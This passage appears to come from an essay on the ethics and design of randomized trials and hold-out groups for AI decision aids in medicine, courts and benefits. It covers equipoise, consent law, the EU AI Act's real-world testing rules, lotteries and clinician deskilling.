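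A new version of the AI may also reopen the question. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics. They describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models will probably perform better. Their trial did not show that the assistant improved patients' health, so a better model would be a good reason to run another trial comparing care with and without AI.

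The argument is weaker if an earlier version has already been shown to help. Clinicians might then disagree about whether the new version is better than the old one, but few would think that patients are better off with neither. Their disagreement would justify an A/B test of the two versions, but not a group that gets no advice. To justify withholding the advice again, the hospital would need a specific reason to doubt that it still helps, such as a shift to much older patients or a new drug that already prevents most readmissions. If any software update were reason enough, a vendor could keep a hold-out going forever by releasing a new version every month.

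A third possible ground for equipoise is disagreement between the AI and the clinician, such as when the AI recommends a call that an experienced nurse thinks is pointless. But Freedman's standard concerns disagreement among experts, and one clinician's disagreement with a machine may just mean that one of them is wrong. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and did not follow it at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

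Disagreement with the AI therefore works better as a way to find cases that may be suitable for a random draw. The hospital could show a sample of disputed cases to independent clinicians and randomize only the kinds of cases on which they disagree. Like other narrow draws, this would provide no evidence about advice that everyone accepts.

Chislett and colleagues' defense of hold-outs does not depend on equipoise. A clinical trial compares a new treatment with a fairly steady standard of care, whereas a risk score gets less accurate over time unless someone retrains it. The hold-out is meant to keep the score useful, even if everyone agrees that patients are currently better off with it. This defense needs a different account of when doctors may give some patients worse care.

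### Replacing equipoise

Miller and Brody argued in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) that research and treatment have fundamentally different ethics. They added in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) that clinical equipoise confuses the principle that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown with the principle that no patient should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo can satisfy the first principle and break the second, because doctors already have antidepressants that work.

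Miller and Brody also doubt that equipoise preserves the doctor's duty to the patient. Doctors are supposed to choose a treatment by judging what is best for each individual. A doctor who assigns treatment at random, and may not even know which drug the patient is taking, isn't making that judgment, even if both drugs are equally good.

Their other main argument is that ethics committees already approve some research that puts participants at risk without benefiting them. Under the usual rules, a committee may approve a study that scans the brains of depressed people who go without treatment for six weeks, if the risks are small enough and the knowledge is valuable enough. Yet clinical equipoise would forbid a six-week placebo trial that withholds treatment from similar people, although the risk is the same and the placebo may make some of them feel better.

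Miller and Brody would instead ask whether the research exploits its participants. They require a valuable question, sound methods, risks that are reasonable given what the researchers expect to learn, independent review, fair selection of participants, respect for them, and their informed consent. This standard could allow a hospital to withhold a proven AI's advice if the likely harm were small. But it sets no fixed limit on how much risk researchers may ask people to accept, and it relies heavily on consent, which hospitals don't usually seek for a hold-out.

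London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, keeps a form of equipoise but bases it on disagreement among experts rather than the individual doctor's uncertainty. Suppose a patient sees two competent doctors, one of whom strongly recommends treatment A and the other treatment B. Neither is uncertain, so under Fried's rule neither may offer a trial. The patient has to pick a doctor, perhaps arbitrarily, and nobody learns which treatment is better. London considers this rule paternalistic and argues that the patient should be free to accept a random draw if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each option for that patient.

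London also argues that society has a duty to do research when experts disagree or don't know what works, provided it shows equal concern for participants. London's model is RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments that led hospitals around the world to change their practice. By this standard, the hospital should test its calls if informed clinicians disagree about them. But if nearly all experts agreed that patients do better with the AI's advice, London's test would not allow the hospital to withhold it, and Chislett and colleagues' dilemma would remain.

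In 2013 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for learning health systems, which gather evidence as a routine part of care. They reject the sharp line between research and treatment and argue that patients, as well as doctors and hospitals, have a duty to contribute to learning. On this view, a hospital that follows its AI for years without checking it neglects that duty. Under the framework, hospitals must also give each patient the best care they can, so it supports randomizing patients between two reasonable kinds of follow-up much more clearly than randomizing that denies some patients a proven benefit.

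### When everyone bears the errors

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a hold-out set. A hold-out confines the harm to the people in it, whereas errors in the score can affect everyone if there is no hold-out.

The individual harm can be small. The plan for updating the pre-eclampsia score would lead to about 41 extra cases over five years, or about one for every 310 women held out.

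The obvious objection is that the 41 women gain nothing from other people's better scores. Doctors have a duty to their own patients, and using one patient to improve the care of strangers seems to violate it. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. The duty to do good requires the individual doctor to consider the score, but it may require a regulator to withhold scores from a random group.

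One reply is that before the draw, every woman has the same chance, about 3%, of being in the hold-out. The plan therefore adds about 1 in 10,000 to her risk of pre-eclampsia, which she might sensibly accept in exchange for a better score. Holding her out would mostly help women who become pregnant later, but she benefits in the same way from earlier hold-outs.

This reply works best when the possible harm is small. Freedman discusses a similar suggestion from the statistician Paul Meier, that most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that others could learn something valuable. Freedman doubts that enough patients would agree, especially among the very ill, and calls such proposals "counsels of desperation." A 3% chance of missing a life-saving treatment is much worse than a 3% chance of missing a slightly useful score, and averaging over the whole population hides that difference.

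Chislett and colleagues conclude that a hospital breaks some ethical principle whether it leaves the score alone, updates it without a hold-out or updates it with one, and that it has to weigh the harms of each option. They insist that a better overall result does not by itself justify withholding scores if the risk to the people held out is unacceptable.

### A readmission score and a sepsis alert

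Chislett and colleagues apply this reasoning to two systems. One is SPARRA, the Scottish score that forecasts each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. The scores are recalculated monthly, and general practitioners can look them up and may follow high-risk patients more closely. No particular treatment depends on the score, and doctors consider it alongside many other things.

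The Epic Sepsis Model monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It updates its forecast every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Treatment may follow within minutes and can save the patient's life.

A hold-out may be defensible for SPARRA, because any harm from a missing score would probably be small and slow to appear, so doctors would have time to notice a problem in other ways. For the sepsis alert, Chislett and colleagues judge that a hold-out would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics," even if patients consented. Withholding an alert could delay urgent treatment, and hospital patients are too vulnerable for researchers to ask them to accept that risk.

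Accurate retraining also matters most for the sepsis alert because, as Chislett and colleagues point out, the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous it usually is to have an inaccurate one. They still reject the hold-out, because a possible benefit to future patients does not justify exposing a current patient to severe and immediate harm.

Their judgment assumes that the alert is accurate enough to help. If a hospital were installing an untested alert, patients without it would get the usual care, and experts might disagree about whether it would save lives or overwhelm staff with false alarms. The hospital could then randomly choose the order in which wards get the alert. Chislett and colleagues mention a randomized trial in Wales that used this design, called a stepped wedge, for a score that forecasts emergency admissions. A new alert would still need close monitoring,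 and the hospital should shorten the rollout if early results clearly favored the alert.

### Withholding an AI assistant in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a primary care company in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there. The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

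The researchers randomly gave AI Consult to 52 officers and switched it off for 51 others. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who saw the advice for some patients might apply it to others. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. Callers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians judged the reported failures. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

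There were good reasons to expect AI Consult to help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 39,849 visits to Penda, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care. Under Fried's rule, a clinician that confident could hardly have agreed to see patients without it.

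But fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In the same study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The tool could also do harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a review of 1,469 records from an earlier version. Physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the tool helped remove completely. Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from that version had found none unsafe. At the rate the physicians found, a sample of 100 should contain about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

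With evidence like this, experts could reasonably disagree about whether patients would be better off. Agweyu and colleagues justified the trial on similar grounds. They argued that language models did well on written test cases, but that there was little evidence from real clinics in poorer countries, and that models trained mostly on data from rich countries might give unsuitable advice.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. These raw figures are misleading because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with the assistant saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest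 benefit or none.

In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If that estimate is right, the 4,654 patients in the control group had about 23 more failures than they would have had with the assistant. The difference could be anywhere from about 60 more failures to about 5 fewer.

Some of the possible losses are serious. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day and sent the child home. Nobody can check what would have happened in a single case, but if she is right, a child whose officer lacked the tool could have gone untreated.

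Researchers can sometimes test advice without withholding it from anyone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a plan for each patient, read an AI's feedback, and then revise the plan if they wished. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement.

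This method avoids most of the ethical problem, but it measures the quality of the plans, not what would have happened to patients who followed them. It also requires a physician to see every patient, so a hospital could afford it only for a small sample.

### When to stop

Equipoise can disappear during a trial. By Freedman's test, a trial should stop once no open-minded clinician who saw the results so far could still prefer the losing treatment, even if the trial has not reached its planned size. Researchers often leave this decision to an independent monitoring board, which sees the interim results while the doctors treating patients do not.

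In the Kenyan trial, the board reviewed safety on a schedule that included a check after the first 1,000 patients. Researchers had to report serious harms to the board within 48 hours, and it could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The final analysis included 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group who went to hospital or died. These numbers are far too small to rule out a difference in rare harms. Detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial.

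The researchers set no rule for stopping early if the assistant proved beneficial, reasoning that it only advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. This reason is unconvincing, because patients in the control group can also lose a benefit when only advice is withheld. The omission probably made little difference, since enrollment lasted only 12 weeks and even the final results showed no clear benefit.

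A longer trial needs such a rule. Suppose our hospital plans to withhold 2,500 calls over a year and checks the results after withholding 1,250. It will stop withholding calls if the measured reduction in readmissions from calling is more than 3.5 percentage points, about three standard errors. If calls lower the risk by 5 points, as the AI predicts, the hospital has about a 90% chance of stopping at that check, and stopping would prevent about 62 readmissions. If calls have no effect, the chance of stopping by mistake is less than 1 in 1,000.

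Stopping a trial early makes it harder to test whether the benefit is as large as the AI claims. If the true benefit is 2.2 points, there is about a 12% chance that the hospital will stop halfway. It can stop then only if the measured benefit is above 3.5 points, so a trial that stops early will exaggerate the benefit by more than half and make the AI's claim of 5 points look more plausible than it should. The hospital should therefore treat the estimate from such a trial as probably too high.

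The hospital could get a better estimate by continuing the trial, but patients would then miss calls that everyone agrees are helpful, which clinical equipoise does not allow. The case for continuing would be stronger if the hospital had too few nurses to call everyone, because some patients would miss a call anyway. The hospital could then draw lots among patients with similar needs, as Kentucky did with its unemployment claimants.

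## Consent, fairness and law

A doctor may feel justified in withholding calls if experts are unsure whether they help, but the patients who miss a call have usually not agreed to take part in a test. How a hospital picks those patients affects whether it can ask for their consent first, and how fair and accurate the comparison will be.

### Choosing who goes without

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to form a hold-out set: drawing individual patients at random, drawing whole clinics or districts, and asking for volunteers.

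An individual draw gives the most accurate results and does not systematically burden any race or sex. But if the hospital asked the chosen patients for permission, some would refuse and the rest would no longer be a random sample, so this method normally means not asking. Chislett and colleagues see this as a problem of honesty, because a patient who has never heard of the hold-out would reasonably expect the doctor to use a risk score if a computer could produce one.

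If the draw picks whole clinics, all the patients at a clinic get the same standard of care, and no doctor has to ignore a score for one patient while using it for the next. Care then depends on where people live, though, and they still have no say. The hospital also learns less from each patient, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. With m patients per clinic, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of

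1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. Suppose the hospital's 50,000 patients belong to 100 clinics of equal size, and a draw picks five clinics to go without calls. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so the 2,500 uncalled patients are worth about 420 individually drawn ones. The margin of error grows from 1.6 percentage points to 3.9.

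Volunteers know what they are giving up and can change their minds, but they may differ from everyone else. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have help at home and half live alone. Without a call, 14% of those with help and 26% of those living alone need readmission, and a call lowers both rates by 5 percentage points. The hospital asks for 2,500 volunteers to go without a call, and 2,000 of those who come forward have help at home.

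| Who goes without a call | Readmitted without a call | Readmitted with a call | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 patients drawn from everyone | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2,500 volunteers | 16.4% | 15.2% | 1.2 points |
| 2,500 patients drawn from a larger group of similar volunteers | 16.4% | 11.4% | 5.0 points |

If the hospital studied only volunteers, it would conclude that the calls barely work. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not correct this error. Adjusting for who lives alone would correct it, but only because that is the one way volunteers differ from other patients in this example, and the hospital has recorded it.

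A better way to use volunteers, shown in the last row, is to ask for consent first and then draw lots among those who agree. Both groups then consist of volunteers, so the comparison is fair, though the result may not apply to people who refused. If a call lowered the risk by 2 points for patients with help at home and 8 points for those living alone, the average benefit across all patients would still be 5 points, but the trial in the last row would find 3.2, because a larger share of the volunteers have help at home. The Kenyan trial of an AI assistant also enrolled only patients who had agreed to take part.

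Asking for consent also creates problems. Chislett and colleagues warn that staff might pressure patients to volunteer. People from a group that rarely volunteers might also feel obliged to do so, so that the next version of the model works for people like them.

### When US rules allow researchers to skip consent

In the United States, the main rules on research with people are known as the Common Rule, which appears in the government's online code of regulations as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). As the text stood on June 4, 2026, it covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. An institutional review board, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, must approve the research, and researchers must normally get informed consent. The board can waive consent if

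- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- they could not practicably use anonymous data instead of any identifiable data they need;
- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare; and
- participants get relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Under the same conditions, the board can instead approve a shorter or altered form of consent. For example, it could let the hospital leave out some of the usual details, but the explanation would still have to be understandable and give patients a real chance to decide.

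Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. If the AI's estimate is right, withholding calls from 100 patients will cause 5 readmissions, which is hard to describe as minimal risk. A board that accepts the estimate should therefore probably refuse the waiver, since granting it partly assumes that the estimate is wrong. The case for a waiver is stronger if the hospital withholds calls only from patients whose estimated benefit is very small, or delays calls by a day instead of withholding them.

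The hospital might argue that asking for consent is impracticable because it would bias the sample. This is a good argument against relying on volunteers to go without calls, but a weaker one against randomizing only people who consent, since that trial is feasible and accurate for those who join. The hospital would have to explain why it also needs results for the people who would refuse. Reasonable boards could disagree about this. In 2013 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research, reported that boards struggled to work out whether and how to apply an earlier version of these conditions.

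If the AI counts as a medical device, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules may apply too. In 2023 the FDA adopted a similar waiver for minimal-risk studies.

### Research or routine improvement

These requirements apply only if the hospital's test is research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A hospital that randomizes calls only to decide whether to keep paying for them can argue that it is improving its own services. If it designs the same test to show other hospitals whether such AIs can be trusted, it is doing research, even though the risk to patients is the same.

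A project in Michigan shows how uncertain the boundary can be. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported that infections fell by up to 66% after intensive-care units adopted simple precautions, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin properly. The federal office that oversees research later decided that the project was research and had needed fuller review. After an outcry, the office said in 2008 that hospitals could keep using the precautions.

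Other hospitals have randomized openly as part of routine improvement. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes ten such projects that NYU Langone Health completed within a year, including one that tested different scripts for telephone calls to patients.

Critics of the distinction point out that it regulates learning more strictly than risk. A hospital that cancels all 50,000 calls to save money doesn't need a review board's approval, but one that cancels 2,500 to find out whether they work might. But a hospital that wants data has a reason to keep withholding calls after it should have stopped, and an outside reviewer can guard against that. The hospital shouldn't be the only judge of which label fits. Even if a test counts as routine improvement, someone independent should check the risks and the rule for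 stopping.

Consent rules also differ between countries. Chislett and colleagues note that UK law does not necessarily require patients' consent to train a model on their records or to use one in their care. But they argue that withholding a score may ethically require consent even where the law doesn't, because it serves the population rather than the patient.

### What the EU requires before launch

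The EU's AI Act has rules for testing high-risk AI on real people. High-risk systems include many used in credit scoring, public benefits and courts, and some AI in medical devices. The Act generally exempts research and development before a system's release, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the law kept by ETO, a research group that tracks AI policy.

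Article 60 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the developer to submit a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

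Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 61*, people must be given certain information before they take part in a real-world test of a high-risk AI system, including the test's purpose, how long they will take part and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. They can refuse or leave at any time without penalty and without giving a reason. The developer must give them a dated copy of their consent. This consent is separate from any that data-protection law requires, according to the official explanation reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*.

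The requirement for reversibility applies to what the AI recommends or decides, not to all the consequences. A nurse can still call a patient whom the AI left off the list, but nobody can undo a readmission. The right to leave can also bias the results, because participants who withdraw may ask the developer to delete their data. If patients who fare badly are more likely to do this, the remaining records will make outcomes look better than they were. The developer should at least report how many people left each group.

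Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026. A regulation signed in July, available on EUR-Lex, left that date unchanged but postponed most duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation also extended Article 60 to more products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

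A developer might argue that Article 60 does not yet bind anyone, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Relying on that argument would be risky, since the article refers directly to the lists of uses and products in the Act's annexes.

More importantly, Article 60 covers only tests that developers run before they release a system or put it into use. If a hospital has already bought a finished AI and randomly withholds its advice, the article neither authorizes the test nor requires consent to it. National rules on medical research, patients' rights and data protection still apply. The Act therefore covers a trial at launch much more fully than a hold-out that a hospital keeps running for years.

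Developers can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the work. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) records detailed EU rules for sandboxes, published on November 11, 2026. Each member country must have access to a working sandbox by August 2, 2027.

### Courts, loans and benefits

A doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest. A judge, a lender or a benefits office has other duties as well, and the person affected relies on a right to a decision based on the rules and the facts of the case. Deciding at random seems to violate that right.

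In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how officials may take away someone's liberty or benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments, the Supreme Court said that courts should weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. Jailing people at random, regardless of the evidence, would fail this test. Randomly withholding the AI's advice is easier to defend. In the Dane County bail trial, a judicial officer still considered each defendant's case and could reach any lawful decision.

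A defendant might still complain that the hidden printout would have helped. The county's best answer was that nobody yet knew whether the printout improved decisions.

An advisory committee of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, proposed conditions for such tests in *Experimentation in the Law* (1981). There should be a need for improvement, real uncertainty about whether the change would help, and no easier way to find out. The results should also bear directly on whether to adopt the change.

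A public benefits agency can't use a random draw to refuse a payment to someone legally entitled to it, but it can randomize what the law leaves open, such as which claimants get a reminder or whose files a caseworker checks first. It may also be able to try a new policy in only some places. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court allowed New York to test work programs for welfare recipients in selected districts, and rejected the argument that equal protection required the state to treat every district alike.

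The Common Rule gives people on benefits less say than it gives patients. A review board can waive consent for a study of a state or local benefit program if the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The risk can be more than minimal, but the board must still find it reasonable. Studies of benefit programs that a federal agency runs or supports are exempt from the rule's consent requirements if the agency lists them publicly before they start. The usual defense of these provisions is that governments can change the programs for everyone without asking. But losing a month's rent money can do far more harm than missing a nurse's call, so an agency should not treat the exemption as proof that a test is harmless.

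A private lender that uses its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids it to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. If a lender turned down a good applicant to gather data, the true reason would be that a computer had picked the applicant at random. The South African lender avoided this problem by randomly approving people it would otherwise have rejected, so the experiment left no rejected applicant worse off. Random approvals can still harm borrowers who take on debts they can't repay.

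Consent is especially doubtful in court, because a defendant in custody may feel unable to refuse a request from the court that will decide whether to release them. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets law-enforcement agencies test an AI without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not affect participants negatively. A test that withholds something useful would have trouble meeting that condition. Courts probably can't use this exception.

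### When a lottery is fairer than a cutoff

A separate objection is that randomization treats similar people differently. It seems wrong for one of two defendants with the same record to face a harsher decision because of a random number, even if both had the same chance of it beforehand.

Fixed rules can also treat nearly identical people differently. Suppose a city has 100 places in a rent-support program, and 200 eligible households have AI scores for need between 68 and 72. The scores are often wrong by 5 points. If the city gives the places to the 100 households with the highest scores, a household with 70.1 might get help while one with 69.9 does not, although the scores are too imprecise to show which needs it more. A lottery would give all 200 households a 50% chance of a place.

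The philosopher John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something and there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery is a way of respecting each claim, because those who lose had the same chance as those who won. A lottery also prevents officials from favoring friends or people who complain loudly.

A lottery can also limit the damage from an AI's mistakes. If the score understates the need of people with irregular work by 3 points, a fixed cutoff may exclude many of the same households every year. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman worry particularly about many organizations using the same algorithm, since one mistake could then shut a person out everywhere. They suggest adding some randomness so that the same people don't always lose.

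In 2008, Oregon had money for about 10,000 new places in a public health insurance program, and about 90,000 people signed up. The state drew names by lottery, which was a fair way to allocate the places and also provided evidence about the effects of insurance. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) compared lottery winners with losers and found that insurance increased the use of health care and reduced medical debt.

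This defense of lotteries depends on scarcity and on nearly equal claims. It would support a draw if the hospital had too few nurses to call everyone. If the hospital has enough nurses, a lottery only distributes the burden of the test fairly, and the value of the evidence has to justify that burden. It would also be unfair to put a household about to lose its home in the same draw as one that could easily wait. Where a draw is fair, the organization should publish who is in it and what their chances are, and let an outsider check that nobody repeated it until a preferred person won.

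### Do people object to the experiment or to what it tests?

A legal and fair test can still anger people. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions. One group of participants read that the director prints them on every doctor's badge, another that the director puts up posters, and a third that the director randomly assigns patients to one approach or the other to see which works better. Participants then rated how appropriate the decision was on a five-point scale.

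In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas including health care and poverty relief, people often rated an experiment comparing two policies as inappropriate even though they accepted giving either policy to everyone. People with more education or scientific knowledge reacted the same way. This seems to be partly because people believe that imposing a policy on half the population requires consent, while imposing it on everyone does not. Some participants also seemed to think that experts should already know what works.

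Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, participants judged either a company's policy or an experiment that included it. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or unequal results. When they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment no more than that policy, and sometimes less.

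The same researchers argued that average ratings could make people seem hostile to experiments when they were not. Suppose half of participants rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half rate badges 2 and posters 5. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone gives the experiment the same rating as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2, although nobody objects to experimenting.

Testing this explanation requires the same person to rate both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies that did this, with 1,955 participants. Many people still disapproved of an experiment after approving of both policies in it, so the averages can't explain the whole effect.

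Later studies disagree about how widespread experiment aversion is. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, found it among both clinicians and the public in the United States. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) argue the opposite in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The safest reading is that some people dislike some experiments simply because they are experiments, and that the reaction depends heavily on the scenario. These studies mostly measure opinions about imagined cases, which may not predict how patients would react to a real test.

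The hospital should expect more resistance than the director with the badges and posters, because many patients would dislike getting no call, even if nobody got one. It could ask a sample of patients to rate three plans: calling everyone, calling nobody, and drawing lots to learn whether calls help. If patients object only to calling nobody, delaying some calls might be acceptable. If they object to the draw itself, explaining why nobody yet knows whether the calls work may help, but keeping the test secret would be risky. Chislett and colleagues warn that hold-outs without consent could damage trust in the health system.

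## How people's adaptation to the AI distorts the comparison

A test can also change the people who work with the AI. If the hospital hides the AI's advice for one patient in twenty, the nurses deciding those cases have still seen its advice for the other nineteen. They may have learned from it, come to depend on it or lost practice at deciding alone. Randomizing who gets a call avoids most of this, because a computer makes that decision, but the results can still mislead when nurses are short of time.

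### Losing the AI is different from never having had it

Suppose a panel of doctors checks the nurses' decisions about whom to call. The invented figures below show how often the nurses are right, depending on whether they have used the AI for the past year and whether they see its advice today.

| Past year | Right with advice today | Right without advice today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI | 88% | 80% |
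| Used it for every patient | 86% | 74% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares two of these figures:

- The global effect compares always having the AI with never having it: 86% − 80% = 6 points.
- The immediate effect is what happens when a nurse sees the advice for the first time: 88% − 80% = 8 points.
- The habituation effect is how much a year's use changes the results of nurses who have the advice: 86% − 88% = −2 points.
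- The skilling effect is how much a year's use changes the results of nurses who no longer have it: 74% − 80% = −6 points.

All four compare nurses at the same date, so the experience everyone gains in a year doesn't count as an effect of the AI. A negative skilling effect is called deskilling.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, and their signs can suggest what to fix. Here the advice helps at first but less later, perhaps because nurses have stopped questioning it or started ignoring it, so refresher training might work. If the advice instead did harm at first and helped later, nurses should practice with it before using it on real patients.

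If the hospital hides the advice in a small share of cases, it compares experienced users who have the advice with experienced users who have just lost it. Let Q(h, z) be the share of right decisions, where h = 1 if the nurse has used the AI all year, z = 1 if the nurse sees the advice today, and both are otherwise 0. The hospital then measures approximately

Q(1, 1) − Q(1, 0) = global effect − skilling effect = 6 − (−6) = 12 points.

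The AI looks twice as useful as it is because half of the apparent benefit comes from the nurses' lost skill. A harmful tool could even look helpful. If nurses who were used to the AI were right only 78% of the time with its advice, it would have lowered their accuracy by 2 points from the original 80%. But the test would show a 4-point benefit, because without the advice they would now be right only 74% of the time.

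The 12 points correctly predict what would happen if the AI broke down tomorrow, but they don't show whether the hospital was right to adopt it or how quickly the nurses would recover their skill without it.

### Signs of deskilling in colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern like this at four centers in Poland that introduced an AI to point out polyps on the screen. As part of a randomized trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

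Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, according to Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills*. The AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations in the same period, yet detection was 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences, but they show how much the choice of comparison matters.

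The evidence for deskilling is only suggestive, because the comparison between the two periods was not randomized. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate still fell after adjustment for age and sex. Reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) warns that other differences between the patients probably remain and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

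Budzyń and colleagues ask whether earlier trials could have found benefits from AI partly because doctors' unaided examinations had become worse. Zhou points out that answering this would require checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had already used AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Before introducing an AI, a hospital can at least measure how well its staff decide without it, and repeat the measurement later.

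### Why hiding advice case by case can mislead

Few trials test for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51, or 19%, examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with use or lingered after people lost access. The count may not be exact, because an AI tool found the trials, screened them and extracted the data. One researcher checked the extracted data and corrected 36 entries on this question.

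Of the 274 trials, 52 randomized individual decisions, as a hospital does when it hides advice for some patients. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives a biased estimate of the global effect if staff respond differently as they see more advice. They model three ways this could happen:

- With growing over-reliance, staff follow the advice more often, whether or not it is right.
- With alert fatigue, staff follow the advice less often each time they see it turn out wrong.
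- With gradual learning, staff follow good advice more often and bad advice less often.

For over-reliance, the bias in a long trial is

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of cases in which staff see the advice, μ is the chance that the advice is right, and β is how much constant exposure raises the chance that staff follow it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, β is 20 percentage points and the hospital hides half of the advice, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06. The trial understates the AI's benefit by 6 points because the nurses have developed only half of the habit they would have under full use.

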